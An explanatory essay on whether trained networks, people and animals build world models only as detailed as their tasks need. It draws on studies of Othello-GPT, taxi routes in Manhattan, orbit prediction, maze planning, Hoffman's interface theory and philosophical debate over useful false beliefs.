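MuZero's training at least compares predicted rewards with real ones. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) trained models without checking any of their predictions. At each step, their agent saw the real environment only with probability p. Otherwise, it saw the output of its own model, which computed a new observation from the previous one and the agent's last action. The agent couldn't tell which kind of observation it was getting. Freeman and colleagues trained the model and the policy together, with the agent's reward as the only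 objective.

Almost any model will do for some tasks. Suppose a pole is nearly upright on a cart, and the agent only has to keep it there. A designer can invent the pole's physics at random, work out how to balance a pole that obeys those physics, and use the same controls on the real one. This works for a wide range of invented physics, so the model can be wrong about the length of the pole and the mass of the cart and still produce a successful policy.

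Swinging the pole up from below and then balancing it is harder, because the agent has to add energy and later remove it. Agents trained on this task still succeeded when they saw only 10% of the real observations. With 5%, they succeeded about half the time.

To find out what the models had learned, Freeman and colleagues used each one as a simulator, trained a new policy entirely inside it, and tried that policy in the real environment. Models from agents that had seen about 3–5% of observations were the most useful. Some of the policies trained in them could swing up the real pole and balance it briefly. But the models were wrong about balancing, and in one of them the pole came to rest at a tilt. An agent can correct small errors near the top if it occasionally sees the real pole, so it depends on the model mainly for the swing. When agents saw the real environment more often, they didn't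 need a model, and training didn't produce a useful one.

The same pattern appeared in a grid world where the agent had to collect apples and avoid fires. When the agent moves, everything it sees should shift the opposite way. One typical model predicted this shift reliably for moves down and to the right but not for moves up or to the left, and two directions are enough in this environment. In a car-racing game, agents could still drive with 70% of the frames missing. Their models predicted small movements of the car and upcoming bends, sometimes bends that weren't there, but tended to ignore the car's forward motion on straight road.

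For comparison, Freeman and colleagues trained a network of the same size to predict the next observation in the swing-up task. Some of the models trained for reward were better than this network as simulators for training a new policy. The advantage disappeared when the predictive network was ten times wider. This fits the earlier finding that fitting a model for its use matters most when the model is small. But the environments are very simple, and results varied widely between training runs.

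### Does a network that plays Othello model the board?

Many recent experiments study sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence. Most use transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer has no explicit world model, so researchers have to look for an implicit one.

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained transformers on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The networks, known as Othello-GPT, were never shown a board, but they learned to predict legal moves. A simple program trained on their internal states could recover the positions of the pieces, and altering those states changed the moves the networks predicted. These results suggest that the networks represent the current position and use that representation to predict legal moves, but not that they predict how the position will change.

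The network may instead have learned many local rules, each of which connects a few earlier moves with the legality of a particular square. Such rules could produce correct moves in familiar games without together describing one consistent board. Legal moves alone can't show which explanation is right. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, and a move is legal as long as the column isn't full. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes only legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

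Vafa and colleagues propose two stricter tests of whether a network has a consistent model. The compression test uses sequences of moves that lead to the same position. The network should accept the same continuations after each sequence, and it fails if it treats one position as several. The distinction test uses sequences that lead to different positions. When a continuation is legal in only one of those positions, the network should accept it there and reject it in the other. It fails if it treats the two positions as the same.

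Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to two of Li and colleagues' networks, one trained on championship games and the other on artificially generated games. The two had done about equally well on the earlier tests. On the new ones, the network trained on generated games did well, but the championship network did badly and usually failed to recognise when two openings led to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues forced unexpected moves into the games, the first network still played legal moves almost every time, while the championship network failed immediately. So the answer to the dispute may depend on the training data. Championship players make only sensible moves, and a network can predict those without being able to handle every board that the rules allow.

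Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, examine how such networks generalise. They give each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, retrain the network on a few labelled games, and check whether it gives the same label to different openings that lead to the same board. The networks did so only weakly, and tended instead to give the same label to boards with the same legal next moves.

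The original task was only to predict the next move, so the theory of state abstraction would allow roughly this grouping. Two boards with the same legal moves now may have different legal moves later, but a transformer can reread the whole list of moves before its next prediction, so it need not lose anything by treating the two boards alike for one turn. The grouping becomes a problem if someone retrains the network for a task that depends on the rest of the board. In the experiments, networks that generalised more by the true state also did better at new tasks that depended on it.

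### Taxi routes and the map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment from 2024 used taxi rides in Manhattan. Their street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "south-west". One transformer learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered distances, and a third from random walks.

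All three networks almost always predicted a legal turn, and the first found the true shortest path on 97% of new trips. But the first two failed when the researchers replaced some of the networks' turns with other legal ones.

| Training routes | Training rides | Compression score | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
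| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

In the 1% column, the first network's success rate fell by 30 percentage points. The shortest-path training rides average about 38 turns, so if each turn has a 1% chance of being replaced, about 32% of such rides include at least one replacement. These similar figures suggest that a single detour was often enough to make the network fail.

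The random-walk network probably coped better than the first network mainly because of the content of its training data, although it also had far more data. The second network had the same design as the random-walk network and ten times as much data as the first, but it did no better than the first. On a shortest path, the network has to predict only the best next turn. On a random walk, any legal turn may come next, so accurate prediction requires information about all the legal turns at every intersection. Fewer errors are therefore harmless, as happens when policies or goals are added to an agent's tasks.

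Even the random-walk network seemed to have learned an inaccurate map of Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues had it generate routes for 6,400 trips and tried to draw a map on which these routes would be possible. This map had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers passing over other streets. They also drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate, and it was much closer to the real Manhattan. They concluded that the network's world model was incoherent.

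Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal states of the same network and came to a different conclusion. For 99.6% of the intersections they tested, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy from these states that the taxi was there. They then edited the states to put the taxi at a different intersection, one move from its destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network chose the move that would reach the destination from the new position. It never chose that move without the edit, and it chose it 8% of the time when the edit used a random intersection.

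The network also represents how moves change the taxi's position, which makes this a world model in the stricter sense. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted the representation of an intersection and then gave the network a move, the representation of the correct next intersection grew most for 77% of streets and was among the top five for 93%. A separate test recovered the right next intersection in 89% of cases.

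The network's map was mostly accurate, but it produced bad routes because it misrepresented the taxi's location. It represents 4,516 intersections in a small part of its internal space, where their representations overlap. If the signal for the current intersection is weak, the overlap can strengthen the representation of another intersection, and the network may then choose a move that is legal only at that other intersection. These errors aren't spread evenly over routes, which may be why Vafa and colleagues' randomly corrupted routes gave a better map.

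The signal was weakest when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such states make up only 0.1% of the states in ordinary training rides, compared with 5.4% in the rides used to draw the map. If the network made an illegal move 10% of the time in these states and never anywhere else, it would make 54 illegal moves per 10,000 in the rides used to draw the map but only one per 10,000 in training, so training would do very little to correct the problem.

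Overlap between the network's representations of two intersections matters least when both have the same legal turns, because a turn chosen for one is also legal at the other. For 91% of intersections, the network's representation is most similar to the average for intersections with the same legal turns. Most of the network's confusions are therefore harmless, and it can often recover its true position from stored information about where it was a few moves earlier.

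These results also change what the compression test appears to measure. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that led to the same intersection. The network represented the correct intersection for both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures came later, when the continuations took the taxi into difficult states. However, the networks trained on shortest routes did lack most of the map. The test for the next intersection succeeded in only 24% of cases for the first network and 12% for the second, even though both planned ordinary trips very well.

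### Orbits without Newton's law

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In a 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues investigated whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

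Vafa and colleagues simulated planets orbiting a sun, recorded their positions at regular intervals, and trained a transformer to predict the next position. It became very accurate, even for solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on a planet. A network that already represented forces should have learned this easily, but the transformer's outputs were badly wrong. When they searched for a formula that fitted those outputs, they got a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the set of solar systems they used.

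One explanation is that the original task didn't require the law. A network given a long stretch of an orbit can predict the next position by continuing the curve. Computing the force as well wouldn't improve its training score.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that this is only part of the explanation. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave the network an unrelated symbol for each one. The symbols therefore did not indicate which positions were close together, and the network had to learn this from the data. After 20 billion symbols of training data, it had done so only roughly, and its internal states represented a circular orbit as a blurred cloud of points. Gravity depends on distance, so a network that represented positions this imprecisely could hardly represent the force correctly.

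In small experiments with simple waves instead of orbits, Liu and colleagues measured how the quality of the learned positions depends on the number of symbols. Their formula implies that keeping the same quality with twice as many symbols requires about 2.2 times as much data. They got better results by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and adding noise to the training positions, which made it less sensitive to its own small errors.

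With these changes, a transformer given a long history of positions learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When Liu and colleagues gave it only the most recent positions, it learned to represent forces instead. Over a short enough interval, the last two positions are enough to calculate the next one with Newton's laws, but they are a poor basis for continuing a curve. Restricting the network's memory therefore led it to the model that physicists consider deeper. Less capacity doesn't always produce a cruder model, because it can remove the shortcut that made the general law unnecessary.

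### Indifferent tasks or imperfect training?

If an error exists because the training tasks didn't penalise it, changing the tasks should remove it. This happened with the taxi routes, where training on random walks produced a good map and training on shortest paths didn't, and with the swing-up agents, which developed a useful model only when they rarely saw the pole.

If an error comes from imperfect training, it should be possible to reduce it without changing the tasks, and Beckmann and colleagues did so. They compared the large random-walk network with a much narrower one trained on the same kind of rides. The narrow network's map was about as good, but the network lost track of the taxi only a third as often and completed 78% of routes with frequent detours, compared with 63% for the large one. So the large network's problem can't simply be a lack of capacity. When they trained the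 narrow network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn, it lost track half as often as before, and the test for the next intersection succeeded in 95% of cases instead of 82%.

In another example, from the grid world with apples and fires, Freeman and colleagues tried two designs for the model. The larger had 10,650 adjustable numbers and could have represented something closer to the ideal predictor. The smaller had only 1,201, but its structure treated every part of the grid in the same way. The smaller design reliably led to more reward, because training could find a good model of that form more easily.

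Both explanations can apply to the same network. In the large taxi network, the errors occur mostly in states that training rides almost never reach, as the theory would suggest. But the network contains the correct map of those places and fails to use it reliably. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal after every move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. They cite a 2026 study by Lepori and colleagues that found a similar problem in language models, which can form a representation from text in their context but fail to use it when a task requires it.

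Earlier tests of language models may therefore have confused a lack of knowledge with unreliable use of it. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4, then one of the strongest models but far weaker than current ones, puzzles about the seating order of three people. It solved every puzzle whose clues determined the order. But when two sets of clues left the same seating orders possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues could be true, so it scored only 0.21 for compression. The test measured only answers, so it can't distinguish an inconsistent model of the seats from a consistent one that GPT-4 didn't always apply.

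The order in which a network learns is some evidence that training favours the knowledge that most improves performance on the task. Beckmann and colleagues tracked a narrow taxi network during training. The network learned early which turns were legal and the rough direction of the destination, and later learned to distinguish intersections with the same legal turns. Knowing the legal turns improves almost every prediction, while knowing the exact intersection helps less often. If training stopped early, the network's model would lack detail useful for its tasks, and a test of its map would find errors that more training would have removed.

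## Do people and animals model only what their tasks need?

Evolution selects animals for what they do, and their brains have limited time and memory, so bounded optimality also makes predictions about them. If a brain uses its resources well, its models should leave out whatever its tasks don't depend on.

### Predicting behaviour from limits

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn this idea into a method for psychology. They apply Russell and Subramanian's definition to the brain, scoring every mind that the brain could run by its expected utility over a lifetime. For a single decision they use a simpler version, in which the best procedure is the one with the highest

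expected utility of its result − expected cost of the time and mental effort it takes

The cost is what the person could have gained by spending the same time and effort on something else. People don't have to do this calculation, because they may already have a good rule from evolution or past learning.

To study an ability, researchers first describe the problem it solves. They then make assumptions about which mental operations people have and how much time and effort each one takes, work out the best procedure, and compare its predictions with what people do. If the predictions fail, they revise the assumptions and try again. Utility-weighted sampling, which simulates extreme outcomes more often than they happen, came from this method.

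Critics object that researchers can make almost any behaviour look optimal by choosing cognitive limits to suit the data. Suppose people hear that the chance of rain is 70% but act as if it were 60%. They may be making the best possible choices from a distorted memory of the number, or poor choices from an accurate one. Their behaviour fits both explanations, but they are resource-rational only under the first.

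Lieder and Griffiths answer that researchers must either base each limit on earlier findings or test it. They agree that the field still lacks a standard way to identify limits, and that researchers may be more likely to publish analyses in which people do well. But in some published analyses, people do worse than the best strategy would allow. When participants earn points for judging quickly and correctly which way a cloud of dots is moving, they collect more evidence before answering than they would if they followed the highest-scoring strategy. Lieder and Griffiths say they are offering a method for studying the mind, not arguing that people are rational.

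Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, goes further and treats failed predictions as the method's main benefit. The paper's example is the study of gravity after Newton, in which gaps between predicted and observed motions led to discoveries, better predictions and further gaps. In psychology, a gap between optimal and actual behaviour can point to an unknown limit. Researchers add the limit to the model, work out the new optimum and compare again. This answers the critics only if a limit that explains one failure also predicts something new. For instance, if people's memory distorts probabilities, the distortion should also appear when they just repeat the numbers they heard.

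### Which obstacles people notice in a maze

In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) tested whether people leave irrelevant things out of the models they plan with. Participants used the arrow keys to move a dot to a goal in mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Every maze had the same cross of black walls, but the start, the goal and the blue obstacles changed. In the first experiment, each maze had seven obstacles, all visible, so participants had the information they needed to model the whole maze.

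Suppose a person plans with a simplified map c that contains only some of the obstacles. The best plan on that map is π_c. Ho and colleagues give the map a value of

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

where U(π_c) is the utility of following the plan in the real maze and C(c) is the number of obstacles on the map. Each step costs 1, so including an obstacle costs as much as taking one more step.

For example, suppose a maze has three obstacles. Obstacle A blocks the direct route, which would take 10 steps. B blocks a detour to the left, which would take 12. C is in a far corner. A detour to the right is open and takes 14 steps.

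| Obstacles on the map | Plan | What happens in the real maze | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Straight ahead | Stuck at A | Very low |
| A | Left | Stuck at B | Very low |
| A and B | Right | Reaches the goal in 14 steps | −14 − 2 = −16 |
| A, B and C | Right | Reaches the goal in 14 steps | −14 − 3 = −17 |

The best map contains A and B. A person using it never goes near B, but the plan would fail if B were not on the map.

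Unlike Definition 6, the formula lowers a map's value for every obstacle on it, even if the person has time and memory to spare. Ho and colleagues leave open how people find a good map. To get their predictions, they worked out the best plan for every possible combination of obstacles and tried each plan in the real maze, which takes far more computation than planning once with the full map. They then assumed that people are more likely to use maps with higher values, which gave each obstacle a probability of being on a person's map.

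In the first experiment, 161 people each completed 12 mazes. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ratings rose by about 0.13 for each standard deviation increase in the theory's predictions.

These ratings depend on people's ability to report their own past awareness, so another experiment tested memory directly. Its mazes included obstacles like B, which matter to the plan but lie far from the best route. The obstacles disappeared as soon as the participant started to move. The participant then saw two obstacles and had to pick the one that had been in the maze. The theory predicted both how often people chose correctly and how confident they were. In a third version, obstacles stayed hidden until the participant pointed at them with the mouse, and the theory predicted which ones people looked at and for how long.

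People might also remember some obstacles better because they are easier to see or closer to the route. To check this, Ho and colleagues had one new group look at the same patterns while waiting for a red dot to appear, and another follow a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's route. Neither group had to plan. The theory still improved the predictions after the researchers accounted for these groups' memories. Its coefficient fell only from 0.65 to 0.58 for accuracy, but from 0.10 to 0.04 for confidence, so seeing and moving may explain a good part of people's confidence.

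A different explanation is that people plan with a complete map and notice certain obstacles only because they imagine routes that run into them. Ho and colleagues simulated two search algorithms that work this way, which tend to predict more awareness of obstacles near the start and in promising dead ends. Eight other rival predictors included an obstacle's distance from the start, the goal and the route. The researchers put all ten into one statistical model with a refined version of their own theory, in which people can change their map as they plan, and then removed the predictors one at a time. For all nine measures of attention and memory, removing their theory's predictor worsened the fit by the largest or second-largest amount. These results strongly support the theory, but it doesn't account for everything people noticed.

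The experiments are evidence that people's maps omit things, which is a much weaker claim than that the maps are false. Someone who has forgotten obstacle C doesn't necessarily believe that its squares are empty. The planner in the formula does treat those squares as open, but its plan never crosses them. The awareness and memory tests can't distinguish a map that leaves that corner blank from one that wrongly shows a clear path there.

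### Seeing payoff instead of quantity

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman makes the bolder claim that evolution has given us percepts that don't resemble the world at all. In *The interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash compare percepts to the icons on a computer desktop. Two files may appear in the same folder although the computer stores them in different places, and the folder is useful because it hides this.

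Hoffman gives the example of an Australian jewel beetle whose males try to mate with a certain kind of beer bottle, which has shiny brown glass that resembles a female's wing cases. He takes this as a sign that the beetles rely on a cue that merely worked where they evolved. But the philosopher Jonathan Cohen has pointed out that the beetle may see the shiny brown surface accurately and make its mistake only in how it responds.

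The main argument comes from evolutionary games, including those that Mark, Marion and Hoffman published in 2010. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) describe such simulations in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*. The agents start with perceptual systems that sort resources into percepts at random. They then choose among resources, and agents that earn higher payoffs leave more offspring. Perceptual systems tuned to payoff took over, and those that preserved the order of the quantities effectively died out. Hoffman, Singh and Mark conclude in *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?* that natural selection can eliminate accurate perception.

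The simulated evolution adds little to the argument. Martínez observes in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* that the strategy with the highest expected payoff always wins these games, so running them amounts to searching for the strategy with the highest expected utility, as in Definition 6.

Berke and colleagues illustrate the argument with a frog that lays its eggs in salty pools, where the eggs fail if the water has too much or too little salt. Suppose there are eleven levels of salt, with payoffs of 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. The frog sees each level as one of two colours. It chooses between two pools with different, randomly selected levels. If their colours differ, it picks the pool whose colour has the higher average payoff, and otherwise it picks at random.

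If salt levels 4 to 8 look green and the rest look red, a green pool is worth 17.6 on average and a red one is worth 4. The frog then earns an average of 13.9 per choice. If the colours instead separate low levels from high ones, the frog earns at most 12.0, with the division after level 3. Under the first scheme, the frog can't tell whether a red pool has too much salt or too little, but this makes no difference to the eggs.

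However, a frog that could see all eleven levels and knew their payoffs would earn 14.9, the highest possible average. Seeing payoff beats seeing quantity here only because the frog can see just two colours. The theory of state abstraction would suggest this result for a small machine with one task.

In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), Prakash and colleagues turn the argument into a theorem. They compare two strategies for an agent whose percepts leave it uncertain about the world. The "truth" strategy estimates the state of the world and acts on that estimate, while the "fitness" strategy maximises expected payoff. The fitness strategy consistently does better, and its advantage grows with the number of possible percepts.

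Suppose the frog knows that one pool is at level 4, which is worth 15. The other has a 40% chance of being at level 6, which is worth 20, and a 30% chance of being at each of levels 1 and 11, which are worth nothing. A frog that settles on the most probable state assumes the second pool is at level 6 and chooses it. That pool's expected payoff is only 8, so a frog that maximises expected payoff chooses the first pool and gets 15.

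The first frog goes wrong by ignoring its uncertainty. A frog with an accurate model would consider all three possibilities, so it would also value the second pool at 8 and avoid it. The theorem is therefore a good argument against acting on a best guess, but a much weaker one against having accurate probabilities.

Prakash, Fields and colleagues add in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* that payoffs rarely preserve the structure of the world, such as the order of its quantities, with the chance of preserving it approaching zero as the number of states grows. For example, there are about 40 million ways to assign eleven different payoffs to eleven levels of salt, and the payoff always rises or always falls with salt in only two of them. But such a count treats every assignment as equally likely. In nature, similar amounts of something usually have similar payoffs, and an animal would have little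 use for perceiving the amount if they didn't.

### One perceptual system, many goals

Suppose a frog also hunts fly larvae, which are most nutritious in fresh water, and its reward for hunting falls steadily from 30 at level 1 to 0 at level 11. If the frog lays eggs and hunts equally often, its average rewards per choice are as follows.

| What the frog sees | Laying eggs | Hunting larvae | Average |
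|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 4 to 8 green, the rest red | 13.9 | 15.0 | 14.4 |
| Levels 1 to 7 green, the rest red | 11.6 | 19.2 | 15.4 |
| The best two colours for each task, changing with the task | 13.9 | 19.5 | 16.7 |
| All eleven levels | 14.9 | 21.0 | 17.9 |

The colours that were best for laying eggs are useless for hunting, because red and green pools contain equally nutritious larvae on average. If the frog has to use the same two colours for both tasks, it does best with a scheme that keeps the levels in order. But if its perception could change with its goal, a separate scheme for each task would be even better.

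Berke and colleagues therefore base their argument on two claims: that perception serves many goals, and that it changes little when the goal changes. As an example of the first, a person may look at a stick and want to know how well it would burn, or whether it would make a good weapon. As an example of the second, the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that the second claim is controversial and present their argument as conditional on it.

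The researchers tested the argument by adding tasks to simulations like the earlier ones. Each population had 1,000 agents, which saw eleven quantities in two colours. An agent made 100 choices in its lifetime and always knew which task it faced, but it couldn't change its colour scheme. The researchers classed a scheme as accurate if it split the quantities at a single point. About 1% of possible schemes do this, so almost every agent in the first generation had an inaccurate one.

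After 1,500 generations with a single task, an accurate scheme was the most common in only 8% of the simulations. The figure was 12% with five tasks, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. Differences between the tasks mattered at least as much as their number. With just two tasks, an accurate scheme was the most common in every simulation when the payoffs overlapped by about 10%, in 91% when they overlapped by about half, and in only about 10% when the tasks were nearly identical.

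"Accurate" here means only that the agent doesn't mix up the order of quantities. With 2,000 tasks, 82% of agents developed a scheme that separated roughly the lower half of the quantities from the upper half, which is accurate in this sense but very incomplete. The simulations also cover only perception of the present, not predictions.

Martínez reaches a similar conclusion with only two contexts. In this model, an agent sees each of three resources in one of four colours and takes the resource whose colour ranks highest. When payoff peaks in the middle of the scale, the best scheme that preserves order earns 0.48 and the best scheme tuned to payoff earns 0.67. Much of the gap comes from the fixed ranking, which forces an agent with an order-preserving scheme to prefer, for example, a black banana to a yellow one. If the agent could rank the colours by how good they are, an order-preserving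 scheme could earn at least 0.63.

The second context comes from bark beetles, some of which choose a tree by its smell and bark colour. In the model, the best smell is near the bottom of the scale for dark trees and near the top for light ones. An agent that preserves the order of the smells can pick the lowest on dark trees and the highest on light ones, which earns it 0.66, compared with 0.44 for the best scheme tuned to payoff. This comparison also depends on the ranking, because the payoff-tuned agent ranks its colours the same way on every tree. The simulations of Berke and colleagues don't have this problem, since their agents work out which colour is worth more for each task.

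Changes in the environment can have a similar effect. In *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, Angelucci and colleagues add such changes to Hoffman's model and find that partly accurate perception then does better.

### Answers from Hoffman's side

Hoffman and Manish Singh (2012) had already considered the problem of many goals. They pointed out that fitness depends on the organism, its state and its action as well as on the world. But they saw "no principled reason why" serving more goals should make perception more accurate, and they left the question open until someone had built detailed models. Berke and colleagues' simulations provide a reason, since each added task can make it harmful to confuse two states that the agent could safely confuse before.

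In a reply to Cohen, published in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), Hoffman argued that percepts are just good enough to beat the competition and represent neither the world nor fitness accurately. The frog's compromise scheme partly fits this description because it is best for neither eggs nor larvae. But it still preserves the order of the salt levels, so a compromise percept isn't necessarily inaccurate.

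Other critics worry that if the theory were true, nobody could know it. In Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, Hoffman's side replies that no scientific theory can be proved true, and that this one makes testable predictions. Being testable may make the theory scientific, but it doesn't solve the problem of the frog's second task.

Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, a recent preprint, tries to settle the dispute with a theorem. An agent has one fixed way of turning states of the world into percepts, and it uses the percept to estimate the payoff in whichever task it faces. If two equally likely states share a percept, the agent's estimates get worse in proportion to

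the average, over tasks, of (payoff in state 1 − payoff in state 2)²

Salt levels 2 and 10 are equally good for eggs, so a frog that only lays eggs loses nothing by treating them as the same. For hunting larvae, however, they are worth 27 and 3. If the frog spends half its time hunting, the average squared difference in value is half of 24², or 288, and the frog loses a lot by treating the two levels as the same.

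With enough percepts, the best system distinguishes exactly those states whose payoffs differ in at least one of the agent's tasks. Adding tasks can increase the number of these distinctions but never reduce it. With too few percepts, the best system uses them where they reduce the average error most, which favours common tasks and those with high stakes. Hoffman's result covers the case of a single task, and the simulations of Berke and colleagues cover a case of many tasks with fixed perception. The disagreement about which perceptual system evolution favours therefore depends largely on how many different goals one representation has to serve.

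In Dalla Riva's theorem, the percepts can be an arbitrary code, as the note about the weather can in Wentworth's theorem. They don't have to resemble what they stand for. A frog that saw the eleven levels as eleven unrelated colours, in no particular order, would still satisfy the theorem.

Even a single need can require an animal to perceive more than payoff if the animal can change how much it has of what it needs. Dalla Riva takes up an earlier argument about animals that have to keep some quantity in their bodies, such as salt, within limits. An animal with too little salt should look for more, and one with too much should avoid it. If both conditions felt equally bad and nothing else distinguished them, the animal wouldn't know which to do.

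Berke and colleagues allow that Hoffman's theory may be right about simpler animals, such as a dung beetle that might have only one use for its ball of dung. They also note that an animal could dedicate a separate dimension of perception to each task if it had more dimensions than tasks. People have far too many goals for that, but the representations they build for a single plan don't have to serve all of them. In the maze experiments, participants' vision had to work for every maze and for the rest of their lives, while each simplified map had to work for only one maze. The map could leave out an obstacle irrelevant to the current route because the participant could look at the screen again and make a new map if the goal moved.

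## Can it be rational to hold a useful but false model?

The people in the maze experiments planned with maps that left out obstacles they didn't need to know about, and few would call that irrational. It is harder to accept that an agent could rationally hold a model that is simply false, however well it works.

A false belief can be rational when the evidence supports it, as when a traveller believes the wrong departure time printed on a ticket. The harder case is a false model that an agent has no reason to hold except that it is useful. Whether it is rational to choose such a model depends partly on who chooses it, a designer or the agent itself.

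### What a designer can see

Loewer (1993), in *The Value of Truth*, puts numbers on an example from the philosopher Stephen Stich. Harry thinks his flight is equally likely to leave at eight or nine. He must leave home at seven to catch an eight o'clock flight, but would rather leave at eight if the flight is at nine. He also thinks the eight o'clock plane has a 2% chance of crashing.

| | Flight at eight, crashes | Flight at eight, safe | Flight at nine |
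|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Utility of leaving home at seven | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Utility of leaving home at eight | 8 | 8 | 11 |

If Harry looks up the time and believes what he reads, his expected utility is 0.5 × 9.8 + 0.5 × 11 = 10.4. If he always believed the wrong time, it would be 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9.0, which is worse than not looking, since he can get 9.9 by leaving home at seven regardless. (Loewer gives 8.9 instead of 9.0 because of a small arithmetic error.)

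Now suppose that a deity knows whether the plane will crash. It lets Harry believe the truth unless his flight is doomed, in which case it makes him believe that the flight leaves at nine, so he misses the plane and survives. His expected utility rises to 0.01 × 8 + 0.49 × 10 + 0.5 × 11 = 10.48, so from the deity's point of view the occasional false belief is an improvement.

The false belief makes up for a true belief that Harry lacks. If the deity had told him about the crash as well as the departure time, he would also have got 10.48. The false belief is better only if Harry can't be given the second fact, for example because his memory has room for "eight" or "nine" and nothing else. The designer of an agent that acts on its own model is in a similar position with the biased coin when the only two models the agent has room for are both false.

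The deity also has to know more than Harry does. If the flight leaves at eight and has a probability c of crashing, leaving home at seven is worth 10 × (1 − c) and leaving at eight is worth 8. The false belief therefore helps only if c is above 20%. At Harry's own estimate of 2%, it would leave him 1.8 worse off.

### What the agent can believe

Harry can't follow the deity's policy by himself. As Loewer points out, anyone who believes that the flight leaves at nine is committed to believing that this is true. Suppose Harry knows that the flight leaves at eight, and a reliable adviser tells him that he would be better off believing "nine". Harry infers that the plane is going to crash, so he stays at home with two true beliefs, that the flight leaves at eight and that it will crash, and no false ones. Loewer can compare the policies only by assuming that Harry forgets which one he chose.

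An agent can use a model that it knows to be false. *Resource Bounded Agents*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that introductory models in physics often leave out friction and air resistance. People who use these models still know that air resistance exists.

Suppose a ball falls towards a robot from 20 metres up, and the robot needs 1.5 seconds to get out of the way. A formula that ignores air resistance predicts that the ball will land after 2.02 seconds. If the ball's terminal speed is 40 metres per second, the true figure is about 2.06. The robot escapes whichever figure it uses. It can also store a note that real falls take slightly longer and that the formula doesn't work for feathers. The robot then plans with a false model but need not have any false beliefs about falling objects.

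The note takes up memory, and checking it takes time. If the robot only ever meets balls, the note never changes the robot's behavior, so a program without it scores at least as well. That program might be bounded-optimal, but if a feather turns up, nothing in it indicates that the formula no longer applies. A program that records that its model is an approximation can stop using the model, an advantage that Harry's installed belief lacks.

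### Do beliefs answer only to evidence?

Many philosophers hold that only evidence can make a belief rational. On this view, bounded optimality is a standard for programs, not beliefs. The deity may have been right to change Harry's belief even though the new belief goes against everything Harry has read, because judging the deity's action is different from judging Harry's belief.

The best argument against calling a useful but false model rational is that usefulness seems to be the wrong kind of support for a belief. McGrath's *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity* gives the example of someone who believes, against the evidence, that they are the most popular person in the neighbourhood. The belief may make them happy, but that doesn't justify it. Helping someone find truths doesn't justify a belief either. Suppose a scientist's unfounded confidence in a theory wins a grant that leads to many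 discoveries. The scientist ends up with more true beliefs, but the original confidence was still unjustified.

McGrath separates the question of why anyone should want beliefs that fit the evidence from the question of how a piece of evidence supports a particular belief. Usefulness may answer the first without answering the second. A designer can have excellent practical reasons to build an agent that follows the evidence, and that agent will follow it even in the rare case where a false belief would serve it better.

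This view seems right about agents that weigh evidence. But Definition 6 doesn't require agents to weigh evidence, and a program that always follows the evidence may perform worse than one that makes a few exceptions. The view also barely applies to programs such as the two umbrella rules, which don't weigh evidence.

### Norms for limited thinkers

Another group of philosophers argues that standards for belief have to fit the thinkers they apply to. Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, starts from the principle that "ought" implies "can". Nobody can be required to do reasoning that is beyond them, any more than they can be required to lift a five-ton boulder. Even when someone can do the reasoning, the time and effort it takes matter, just as it may be irrational to walk from Oxford to London when there is a train.

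Even simple-looking requirements can be beyond any real thinker. One example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, is the rule that one's beliefs should be consistent. Checking 140 logically independent beliefs means considering 2^140 combinations of true and false, or about 1.4 × 10^42, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years.

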